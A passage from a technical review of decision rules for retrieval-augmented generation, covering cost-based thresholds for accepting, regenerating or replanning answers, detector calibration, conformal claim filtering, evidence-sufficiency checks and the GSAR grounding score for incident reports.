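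*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) derives a similar result for agents that can repair a plan, make a new one or give up. If a new plan is worth less than giving up, the agent should never replan, and at most one cut-off remains, between repairing and giving up.

Regeneration can also spoil a sound answer. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) compares the chance of fixing an unsound answer, α, with the chance of spoiling a sound one, β. Another repair improves the expected result only if the probability that the answer is already right is below α/(α + β). In the three-action example, if regenerating and replanning each spoil one sound answer in ten, the lower cut-off stays at 0.64 because both actions carry the same risk, but the upper one falls from 0.95 to 0.76. Answers between 0.76 and 0.95 were worth regenerating before but should now go straight through.

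The values of *g* and *h* also differ between answers. Suppose again that regeneration fixes only misreadings, while replanning also makes up for missing evidence. An answer has a 60 percent chance of being sound, a 30 percent chance of containing a misreading and a 10 percent chance of lacking evidence. Regenerating has an expected cost of 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12, less than the 20 for replanning. If the chance of a misreading is instead 10 percent and the chance of missing evidence is 30 percent, regenerating costs 32 and replanning is better, although *p* is still 0.6. *CATWAY* (2026) handles this kind of case for a robot by estimating the probabilities of four states and choosing the one of three actions with the lowest expected loss.

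*BELIEFRAG* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the value of another search. Its controller searches again only if one more retrieval has a high enough estimated chance of making the question answerable, not whenever it is uncertain. Otherwise, it answers from what it has or abstains.

Fixed thresholds, such as those in Kamelhar's GSAR, can be right for only one combination of losses and repair rates. *CATWAY* keeps the probability estimate separate from the table of losses, so an operator can change the losses without refitting the estimate. This separation comes from the older field of three-way decision theory, in which the middle action is to defer. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan application if the probability of repayment is at most 0.286, approves it if the probability is at least 0.947, and investigates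 in between. The bank's investigation gathers more information, whereas regeneration retries with the same evidence and takes little compute.

### Why the supported fraction is not *p*

The RAGAS score shouldn't be used in these formulas as the probability that an answer is sound, because it measures the fraction of claims with support. For example, an answer with four supported claims out of five scores 0.8, but it has zero chance of being sound if soundness requires support for every claim and the judge made no mistakes.

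Longer answers are less likely to be fully supported, even when their average score is the same. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being supported, answers with five and twenty claims would both score 0.95 on average, but the five-claim answer has a 77 percent chance of being fully supported and the twenty-claim answer only 36 percent.

Measurements confirm that the same fraction can go with very different values of *p*. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, had two models answer questions with an agent that decides for itself when to search again. Before any filtering, the results on two of their three datasets were:

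| Model and dataset | Claims with support | Answers with full support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 87.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 88.0% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 86.4% | 66.8% |

Each model labelled its own claims, so the comparison between models is rough. Even so, in every row about 87 percent of claims were supported, while the share of fully supported answers ranged from 67 to 85 percent.

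Requiring full support may also be too strict, since an answer whose only unsupported claim is a reminder to cancel the trial is probably fine. The designer has to decide which errors count towards *L* and define soundness to match. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lets the user measure loss by whether an answer contains any unsupported claim or by the fraction of its claims that are unsupported, but the user must declare which in advance. The paper's own score reflects how much more probable the evidence makes the answer's wording, and the paper calls it "a score, not a truth label".

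Turning a score into *p* takes labelled answers. Suppose people check 50 answers that scored about 0.8 and find that 30 are sound. Then *p* is about 0.6 for that score, and with the example's cut-offs the system should replan. A team can estimate *p* this way for each range of scores, or fit a smooth curve through the estimates.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, use a small classifier to decide when a content-moderation model should escalate a case. They train it to predict whether the model's decision is right, using the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and any flags in its output for inconclusive evidence or unclear policy. The flags also help with routing, since cases with inconclusive evidence go to a senior reviewer, while an unclear policy leads to a change in the guidelines.

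They chose the threshold by trying values between 0.35 and 0.70 on held-out cases and keeping the one with the lowest cost. This method works without calibrated probabilities, but the result depends on the cost formula. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so the two-action rule would put the threshold at 0.36. But their formula adds the full cost of an error when the system misses one and subtracts the same amount when it catches one. Counting errors twice moves the ideal threshold to 0.68. The best value in their tests was near 0.5.

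### How well detectors estimate *p*

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A detector that always outputs 0.9 and is right 80 percent of the time has an ECE of 0.10.

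A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates its own answer | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Agreement between several samples | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.083 |
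| Language-model judge | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval followed by entailment | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers, had by far the best calibration but ranked answers little better than chance. In an extreme case, if 20 percent of a system's answers are unsound, a detector that gives every answer a 20 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, but it would lead to the same action for every answer. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the scores of three methods, including semantic entropy, ran in the wrong direction and Cherif reversed them only after seeing the results. These models are also far weaker than current ones.

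A designer should generally choose a detector by how well it ranks outputs and then calibrate it, because rescaling the scores can correct the probabilities but not a poor ranking.

Calibration also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector passes 90 percent of sound answers and 30 percent of unsound ones. If 90 percent of all answers are sound, an answer that passes has a 96 percent chance of being sound, and the system in the three-action example would accept it. If only half are sound, the chance is 75 percent, and the system would regenerate the answer.

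Hallucination rates in *HalluScan* ranged from 2.5 percent of answers on a multiple-choice science test to 93 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Cherif tuned thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. On the science test, thresholds tuned on the other two datasets had an average F1 of 0.06, about the same as flagging every answer. Even thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA itself reached only 0.85 there, while flagging every answer would have scored 0.96. Cherif concludes that each domain needs its own threshold.

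*LatentAudit* (2026) reports better transfer for a detector that reads the answering model's internal activations. Applying settings fitted on biomedical questions to HotpotQA, or the reverse, lowered AUROC by only 2 to 3 points. But AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks answers, so this result doesn't show whether the threshold also transferred.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, with five decision models, which are newer judges that choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each. On 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and two of the decision models, pplx and jev, all had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6 percent, but their error rates differed. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 percent of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 28.8 percent of the others. The corresponding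 figures were 20.6 and 14.4 percent for jev, and 31.5 and 3.2 percent for pplx.

Which judge is cheapest depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of escalating an answer. The table applies these error rates to a system that escalates every flagged answer to a person who is always right. An error costs 100, and each column assumes a different escalation cost. About 35 percent of the answers contained a hallucination.

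| Policy | Escalating costs 50 | Escalating costs 25 | Escalating costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 24.2 | 17.7 | 12.4 |
| jev | 25.9 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.0 | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Escalate everything | 50 | 25 | 5 |

At a ratio of 2, pplx has the lowest cost. At a ratio of 20, it costs more than twice as much as escalating everything, and even GPT-6 Sol costs only slightly less than that policy. All three judges used a cut-off of 0.5, which is wrong for a ratio of 20, where the rule would flag any answer with more than a 5 percent chance of a hallucination.

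Moving the cut-off that far helps only if the extreme probabilities are reliable, and often they aren't. Across all five types of hallucination in the study, GPT-6 Sol gave 88 percent of its verdicts a confidence of at least 90 percent, and those verdicts included 69 percent of its errors. Four of the five decision models were mildly overconfident, with expected calibration errors between 0.083 and 0.136, compared with 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol. The fifth, GPT-6 Luna, was worse than GPT-6 Sol, at 0.187. For the decision models, the dataset explained 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model explained 15 percent, which is another reason to calibrate on a system's own data.

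Confidence was still good enough for deciding when to consult a second model. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues took the cases where their best decision model was least confident and sent them to another decision model. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6 percent, higher than GPT-6 Sol's, at a few percent of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

### Choosing a share of answers instead of a threshold

A team that can't calibrate its detector, or that has a fixed number of reviewers, may choose what share of answers to accept. It might answer the 80 percent of questions with the best scores and abstain on the rest. This is called fixed coverage, and it only needs the scores to rank the answers.

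Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, argue that changing the detector at fixed coverage also changes which questions go unanswered, although they didn't measure this directly. They tested four detectors on two compressed models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Semantic entropy was the worst detector for the Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.691, and the best for the Qwen model, at 0.892. A simple measure of word overlap between sampled answers was best for Llama and third for Qwen. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.80. However, Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so the confidence intervals overlap widely and the reversal could be chance.

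Those low numbers also show a weakness of fixed coverage. A system that must answer 80 percent of the questions gives 160 answers, and even with a perfect detector, at least 148 of Llama's and 155 of Qwen's would be wrong. A threshold based on costs would make the system abstain on nearly all the questions.

### Conformal claim filtering

Conformal claim filtering deletes doubtful claims and sends the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Its threshold comes with a statistical guarantee that doesn't require calibrated scores.

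The procedure starts with a set of calibration questions. The system answers each one, splits the answer into claims and scores every claim. A person or a language model then labels which claims have support. For each answer, the system records the highest score that any unsupported claim received, since deleting everything up to that score would leave only supported claims. It sorts these values from lowest to highest. For *n* questions and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the value at position

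*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

When a new answer arrives, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers. Two have no unsupported claims, and the highest unsupported scores in the other seven are 0.21, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47, 0.58 and 0.72. For a target of 80 percent, *k* is 8. The two clean answers come first in the order, so the eighth value is 0.58. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the highest unsupported score in its answer is equally likely to fall into any of the ten positions before, between and after the nine values. In eight of these, the score is no higher than 0.58, and the filter removes every unsupported claim.

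With probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in the answer has support. This guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from the same stream.

The guarantee holds on average over questions, so it may fail for a particular topic. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that covers chosen subgroups. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, because it contains no unsupported claims.

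A poor scoring method makes the filter delete more claims, though it doesn't break the guarantee. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) multiply the question's similarity to a passage by the passage's similarity to the claim, and score the claim by the highest product over all passages. The claim "Verification is not required" is about the same subject as a passage that requires verification, so it could score as high as a correct claim. The threshold then has to rise until it removes such claims, which also removes many correct ones.

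*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores support and contradiction separately. Its guarantee covers whether the relevant passages end up in the sets of supporting and refuting evidence, provided retrieval found them. The verdict on the claim still depends on how good the scorer is.

Rehman and Yeh tested the filter on multi-hop RAG, in which the results of one search shape the next. They used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets, with half of the questions for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. Without filtering, 56 to 76 percent of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. At a target of 95 percent, the success rate rose to between 96 and 97 percent, but the filter kept only 4 to 31 percent of the claims and left 49 to 90 percent of the answers empty.

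The results for GPT-4o mini show how much the cost varies between datasets:

| Dataset and target | Claims kept | Answers not empty | Fully supported among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 80% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA, 90% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |
| Natural Questions, 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions, 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
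| Natural Questions, 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

On TriviaQA, the stricter filter produced fewer but better answers. On Natural Questions, it produced mostly empty answers, which accounted for about 90 percentage points of the 96.4 percent success rate at the highest target. The few non-empty answers were hardly more reliable than those at the 80 percent target.

The small calibration set probably made matters worse. With 30 questions and a target of 95 percent, *k* is 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set, and a single unusual claim can determine it. For a target above 96.8 percent, *k* would be 31, and the filter would delete everything because 30 questions don't provide a 31st value.

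GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did better but still lost most of its content. In Rehman and Yeh's test of agents that choose their own searches, the filter kept 11 percent of the model's claims on Natural Questions at the 95 percent target and left a non-empty answer to 17 percent of the questions. Of these answers, 89 percent were fully supported, compared with 65 percent without the filter.

The guarantee weakens when the claims being filtered differ from those used for calibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on claims from other models. The success rate could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored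 the target but left many more answers empty. They had supplied all the relevant reference material, so a system with imperfect retrieval could do worse. They also found that small entailment models score claims about as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

A conformal target of 95 percent differs from the 0.95 cut-off for accepting an answer in the three-action example. The cut-off applies to the answer the system is about to send, while the target is an average that includes empty answers. The GPT-4o mini answers on Natural Questions that remained after the 95 percent filter had about a 72 percent chance of being fully supported, so with the example's costs and repair rates, the system should regenerate them.

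## Judging the retrieved evidence before an answer is written

A detector that checks only the finished answer often can't distinguish missing evidence from misread evidence. Some systems therefore compare the retrieved passages with the question before writing an answer, and search again if the passages don't contain enough evidence. This check can take less time than writing the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes one that takes 36.5 milliseconds per question, while 12 language models took a median of 92 to 855 milliseconds to write a short answer.

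The property to measure is evidence sufficiency, meaning whether the retrieved evidence contains enough information to answer the question. An influential early design measured the relevance of each document, which is a weaker property.

### Corrective RAG

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. After the search, a small language model called the retrieval evaluator reads the question together with each document, usually ten in all, and scores the document's relevance from −1 to 1. Two thresholds turn the scores into one of three verdicts, and each verdict triggers an action.

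| Verdict | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one document scores above the upper threshold | Filter the documents and use them |
| Incorrect | Every document scores below the lower threshold | Discard the documents and search the web |
| Ambiguous | Any other case | Use the filtered documents and the web results |

To filter a document, the system splits it into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator, drops any that score below −0.5 and keeps the best five. For a web search, ChatGPT first reduces the question to keywords, so "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" becomes "Henry Feilden, occupation".

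Yan and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment rather than by weighing the consequences of errors. On PopQA, a set of short questions about little-known people, places and works, they used 0.59 and −0.99. The system therefore labels the retrieval "correct" if a single document scores 0.60, however poor the other nine are. It discards the documents only if all ten score below −0.99.

With a Llama 2 model writing the answers, Corrective RAG raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5 percent with plain RAG to 54.9 percent. Filtering contributed more than the choice of action. Without filtering, accuracy fell to 49.8 percent, below plain RAG. Treating every retrieval as ambiguous gave 52.7 percent, so using the verdicts to choose an action added about two points.

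In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) ran the original evaluator with a newer model, Phi-3-mini, and no web search, then counted the correct answers under each verdict.

| Verdict | Share of questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

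Phi-3-mini answered correctly more often when the evaluator rejected every document than when the evaluator was unsure, because after a rejection the model answered from its own knowledge. Searching Wikipedia raised accuracy to 23.0 percent on questions where the evaluator was unsure. But accuracy over all questions fell from 54.4 to 53.2 percent, when it should have risen if only those questions had been affected.

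Yalavarthi also examined which words drove the evaluator's scores in nine examples, and found that the evaluator mostly matched names. It gave a low score to a document that correctly answered "Who directed Titanic?", probably because its training data contained few film titles. On a science test whose questions seldom name anyone, it rated 88.3 percent of retrievals ambiguous. It made the opposite error on 40 questions about people's religion, where its most common verdict was "correct" but only 5 percent of the answers were right. The passages were probably about the right person without mentioning a religion.

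Self-RAG, another method from the same period, uses the answering model itself to judge passages instead of a separate evaluator. Its developers trained the model to output special reflection tokens, which mark when it should retrieve and how useful a retrieved passage is. The drawback is that every new model needs this training. Accuracy on PopQA was 54.9 percent with Self-RAG's own trained model, but 29.0 percent when Yan and colleagues tried the method on an ordinary Llama 2 model.

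Later designs improve on both methods by judging whether the passages together are sufficient. Search agents can also repeat this check after every search.

### What counts as sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. A running system can apply this definition because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Like faithfulness, sufficiency doesn't depend on whether the evidence is true, so an outdated page can count as sufficient.

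Retrieved evidence can mention everything in the question and still be insufficient to answer it. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the evidence sufficient.

To label evidence automatically, Joren and colleagues prompt a language model to list the smaller questions that lead to an answer, work through them, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. They tested this on 115 human-labelled pairs of questions and passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label in 93.0 percent of cases when given one worked example, and in 87.0 percent without it. Checking whether the known right answer appears in the text agreed in 80.9 percent, but a running system couldn't use that method. With so few pairs, the true accuracy of the best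 labeller could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 96 percent.

The same pairs show how models from 2024 behaved with and without sufficient evidence. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
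| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Models abstained much more often when the evidence was insufficient, but every model still answered at least a quarter of those questions. Explicitly telling models to abstain doesn't solve the problem, at least for smaller open models. Chen and colleagues told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0 to 99.3 percent of the questions with insufficient evidence. Some also refused to answer questions with sufficient evidence, up to 29.7 percent of them.

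### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A system that abstained whenever the evidence was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three larger question sets, Joren and colleagues found that the leading models correctly answered roughly 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient evidence. Some of the correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases, the model supplied a missing link from its own knowledge, or the labeller had made a mistake.

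Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. They fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two into a probability that the answer is wrong:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *a* − *b* × (sufficiency label) − *c* × (confidence)

The system abstains if the risk is above a chosen threshold. With invented weights of *a* = 2, *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 4 and a threshold of 20 percent, the decisions are:

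| Evidence | Confidence | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.70 | 9% | Answer |
| Sufficient | 0.40 | 25% | Abstain |
| Insufficient | 0.95 | 14% | Answer |
| Insufficient | 0.70 | 31% | Abstain |

An answer with high confidence can be accepted despite insufficient evidence, but low confidence rules an answer out even when the evidence is sufficient. The confidence figure comes from the answering model, so this method needs at least a draft answer.

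Adding the sufficiency label helped most on HotpotQA. At the same share of questions answered, the label raised accuracy by more than 10 points for Gemma in the strictest settings, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when that model answered about 70 percent of the questions. On MuSiQue, a harder set that requires combining several documents, the label made no difference for Gemma, and its regression weight was zero. The labelling method may have limited the gains. To save computation, the researchers used a smaller labeller that read the evidence in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and they counted the evidence as sufficient if any single chunk was, so the method misses answers whose parts lie in different chunks.

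A company that needs to trace every answer to its own documents may still prefer a system that abstains or searches again when the evidence is insufficient.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train a model to abstain by replacing a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know". After training, the Mistral model abstained on about 2 percent of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8 percent, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4 to about 75 percent.

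### How well a small model can measure sufficiency

Chen and colleagues' scorer, RINSE, adds three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads all the passages together rates them as sufficient. It corrects each signal for the number of passages.

The test pairs sufficient evidence with similar but insufficient evidence and measures how often a method scores the sufficient version higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Across six datasets, RINSE was right in 83.7 percent of pairs, a frontier model in 78.4 percent and Self-RAG in 74.6 percent. On its weakest dataset, RINSE was right in 68.4 percent.

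Such tests are easy to get wrong because superficial clues can produce high scores. On one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones in 99.3 percent of pairs. The figure dropped to 57.3 percent when the unanswerable questions had been written by people about the same passage. RINSE's lead over the frontier model also depends on clues of this kind. On the IIRC dataset, the number of passages alone gave the right order in 89.1 percent of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE and the frontier model both ordered about 77 percent correctly.

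These figures measure only ranking, so the score would still need calibration and a threshold before it could trigger searches.

### Naming the missing fact

A low sufficiency score signals that a system should search again, but doesn't show what to search for. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) also lists what is missing, and the list guides the next query. On HotpotQA the judge was conservative. It wrongly accepted insufficient evidence in 6.44 percent of cases, but labeled 31.60 percent of the sufficient cases insufficient.

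Before searching, CERTIFY (Zhang, 2026, *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*) uses a language model to split the question into the single facts an answer requires. For "What is the longest a free trial can last?", these would be the normal length, the length of the extension, and the sum of the two. CERTIFY then searches for each fact separately, and a model checks whether a passage states it.

CERTIFY then uses a set of rules to determine whether the evidence is sufficient. Each rule has the form "if all of these facts are known, this other fact is known too". CERTIFY starts with the facts in the passages and applies the rules until they add nothing new, a procedure called Horn closure. The evidence is sufficient if the result includes the answer. If the retriever found the 14 days but missed the seven-day extension, the rule for the sum can't apply. CERTIFY then abstains and reports the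 length of the extension as the open requirement, which could serve as the next query.

A passage can also state the right kind of fact about the wrong thing, such as the extension for a business plan. CERTIFY therefore checks that the passage's title matches the subject of the requirement, or asks a model to confirm the match. In a search over 21 million Wikipedia passages, this check improved the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by 4 to 13 points.

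Zhang tested CERTIFY on three sets of multi-step questions, each paired with a version in which a needed fact had been deleted from the document collection. CERTIFY named the deleted fact in 87.6 percent of the cases where the gap could be traced. When the evidence was sufficient, it passed on only the passages needed for the answer. Answers written from these passages were correct 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for answers written from everything the search returned.

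Zhang proves that the decision is sound, assuming that the list of requirements and the links between passages and facts are correct. Language models produce both. The method makes many model calls before it computes the closure, which needs none.

### Checking an agent's next step

After every search, a search agent must decide whether to search again or answer. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make this decision. At each step, the program randomly proposes SEARCH or ANSWER. The model first writes out whether the proposed action is appropriate, then chooses its own action, which may differ from the proposal.

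In one test question, the agent had to give the other name of the earl connected with Mold Castle. The first search found Hugh d'Avranches, Earl of Chester. An agent trained with GiGPO, a competing method, stopped there and gave the title as the answer. The MetaRAG agent rejected a proposed ANSWER because the other name was still missing, searched again and found "Hugh the Fat".

During training, a separate prompt asks the same model whether it can answer the question confidently, yes or no. The score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". A step counts as consistent if the model answers when this score is positive or searches when it is negative. The reward for a whole attempt is

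reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

The reward is about 1.07 for a correct answer after three steps, two of them consistent, and zero for a wrong answer. The model therefore can't get a reward merely by acting in line with a mistaken estimate.

The table gives averages over seven question sets for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Version | Accuracy | Searches per question |
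|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 |
| GiGPO with the verification prompt added at run time | 39.3% | 1.36 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| MetaRAG with verification switched off at run time | 41.5% | 1.45 |
| MetaRAG trained without the consistency reward | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| MetaRAG trained without verification | 40.4% | 1.38 |

The gain over GiGPO is modest, and nearly all of it remains when the verification step is switched off after training. Adding the step to a model trained without it didn't help. Verification therefore seems to help mainly during training. The consistency reward reduces the number of searches but doesn't improve accuracy.

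Qi and colleagues also had another language model judge whether the agent gave each final answer before it had enough evidence. It judged 35.6 percent of answers premature for GiGPO and 30.1 percent for MetaRAG. Premature answers may persist because the yes-or-no prompt is about whether the model can answer, not whether the evidence contains the answer. A model that learned last year's trial terms in training could answer yes without having retrieved the current ones.

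### Scoring each part of a question

Elchafei and colleagues designed their diagnosis for analysis after the fact, but it shows what a more detailed check would look like. For every question, they build a table with one row per sub-question and one column per retrieved passage. The cells hold two kinds of score. The similarity score measures how similar the sub-question and the passage are. The grounding score is the probability that the passage implies the model's answer to the sub-question minus the probability that the passage contradicts that answer.

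A small gap between the two highest similarities in a row is a warning sign. In the Sugar Bowl example, the best two passages for the first sub-question scored 0.82 and 0.72. For the second, whether Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy, two passages tied at 0.77, which may mean that the retriever found no clear best match.

Elchafei and colleagues then sort each sub-question into one of five categories. Two are retrieval failures and "overridden" evidence. In the other three, the passages contradict or fail to support the answer (7.5 percent on the medical questions), retrieval corrects a model that would otherwise be wrong (38.1 percent), or the model is right with or without the passages (19.0 percent).

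Checking the retrieval results for each part of a question can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. Retrieval found nothing relevant for about 44 percent of medical sub-questions that concerned time or had a yes-or-no answer, roughly six times the overall rate. A system could send new queries for only the sub-questions that lack relevant evidence.

The full diagnosis takes too many model calls to run on every question. The questions split into seven or eight parts on average, and the model answers each part three times, which makes an average of more than 20 calls per question. Only the similarity scores are available before the model writes anything, and they measure whether the evidence is relevant, not whether it is enough to answer the question.

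### Misread evidence

A sufficiency check takes the question and the passages as input, but not the answer, so even a perfect check cannot distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one. For example, if the documents allow one extension, the evidence is sufficient whether the answer gives one extension or two.

The next table uses Joren and colleagues' figures for the 115 labelled pairs to compare each model on its own with the same model behind a perfect sufficiency check, which blocks every question with insufficient evidence.

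| Model | Wrong answers, no check | Wrong answers, perfect check | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30 of 88 (34%) | 9 of 62 (15%) | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 of 80 (26%) | 2 of 56 (4%) | 5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 of 84 (40%) | 16 of 61 (26%) | 5 |

The check would remove most of Claude's errors but only half of GPT-4o's, and it would also remove 12 of GPT-4o's correct answers. Some of the remaining errors are not misreadings, because a source sometimes disagrees with the reference answer.

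Commercial systems also fail when the retrieved text contains the right answer. In a pilot run of CustomGPT.ai's product, do Rosario and colleagues found this in a third of the failures, where the system had either abstained or answered incorrectly.

A check must also examine the answer to catch a misreading. *SURE-RAG* (2026) takes the question, the evidence and the finished answer, and labels the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. A system can also run a sufficiency check and then a faithfulness detector. It should regenerate the answer if the evidence is sufficient but the answer is unfaithful, and replan if the evidence is insufficient. Doctor-RAG, which repairs failed answers, checks sufficiency as one step of its diagnosis.

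Even an imperfect sufficiency judge can be good enough for this choice. In the earlier example, regenerating cost 1, replanning cost 10 and a wrong answer cost 50, and half the flagged answers needed new evidence. With the error rates of the *S2G-RAG* judge, the average costs would be:

- misread evidence: 0.684 × 1 + 0.316 × 10 = 3.8
- missing evidence: 0.936 × 10 + 0.064 × 51 = 12.6

The overall average is 8.2, compared with 10 for always replanning, even though the judge is right only about 81 percent of the time. Most of its errors are needless searches, which do less harm than its other errors. Regenerating first and checking again would average less than 8.2 if the second check missed fewer than about 11 percent of wrong answers. However, the judge's error rates were measured on ordinary questions, and flagged answers may be harder to diagnose.

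## GSAR: four classes of claim, one score, three actions

GSAR (Grounding-Stratified Adaptive Replanning), which Kamelhar of Oracle published in April 2026, is meant to choose the system's next action from a single check of the finished text, instead of separate checks of the evidence and then the answer. A judge sorts the text's claims into four classes, a formula turns the classes into a score, and two cut-offs on that score determine whether the system accepts the text, regenerates it or replans.

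The framework is for investigating technical incidents. An alert, an anomaly or an operator's request starts an investigation, and a coordinating program sends specialist agents to areas such as databases, storage and networks. Each agent queries live systems and summarises what it finds. The coordinating program merges the summaries into a report on the cause for an engineer or an automated repair system.

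Such reports mix readings with guesses. In an example from the documentation for Kamelhar's framework, a report states that a configuration change caused an outage, but the evidence shows only that the change happened thirty seconds before the outage.

### From claims to a score

The judge receives the report and everything the specialists collected. It splits the report into claims and puts each one in a class.

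| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Grounded | The evidence supports the claim |
| Ungrounded | The evidence doesn't support the claim, but doesn't conflict with it either |
| Contradicted | The evidence conflicts with the claim |
| Complementary | The claim adds a valid alternative view that neither repeats nor contradicts the others |

The complementary class is the unusual one. An incident may have two plausible explanations, such as an overloaded processor and a regional network fault, and an engineer would want to know about both.

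The judge also labels each claim with the kind of evidence behind it, and each label has a weight. These are the defaults:

| Evidence type | Used for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tool match | A claim that traces directly to a tool's output | 1.00 |
| Specific data | A value from a structured field | 0.95 |
| Signal match | Something in the original alert | 0.90 |
| Complementary finding | An alternative view | 0.85 |
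| Synthesis | A combination of several specialists' findings | 0.80 |
| Negative evidence | The absence of a signal | 0.70 |
| Inference | The model's own reasoning, without tool support | 0.60 |
| Domain | Textbook knowledge | 0.60 |

Let *G*, *U*, *X* and *K* be the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims. The score is

*S* = (*G* + *K*) / (*G* + *U* + ρ*X* + *K*)

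where ρ, the contradiction penalty, is 0.5 by default. The system accepts the report if *S* is at least 0.80, regenerates it if *S* is at least 0.65 but below 0.80, and replans if *S* is lower. A report without any claims gets 0.5, which leads to a replan.

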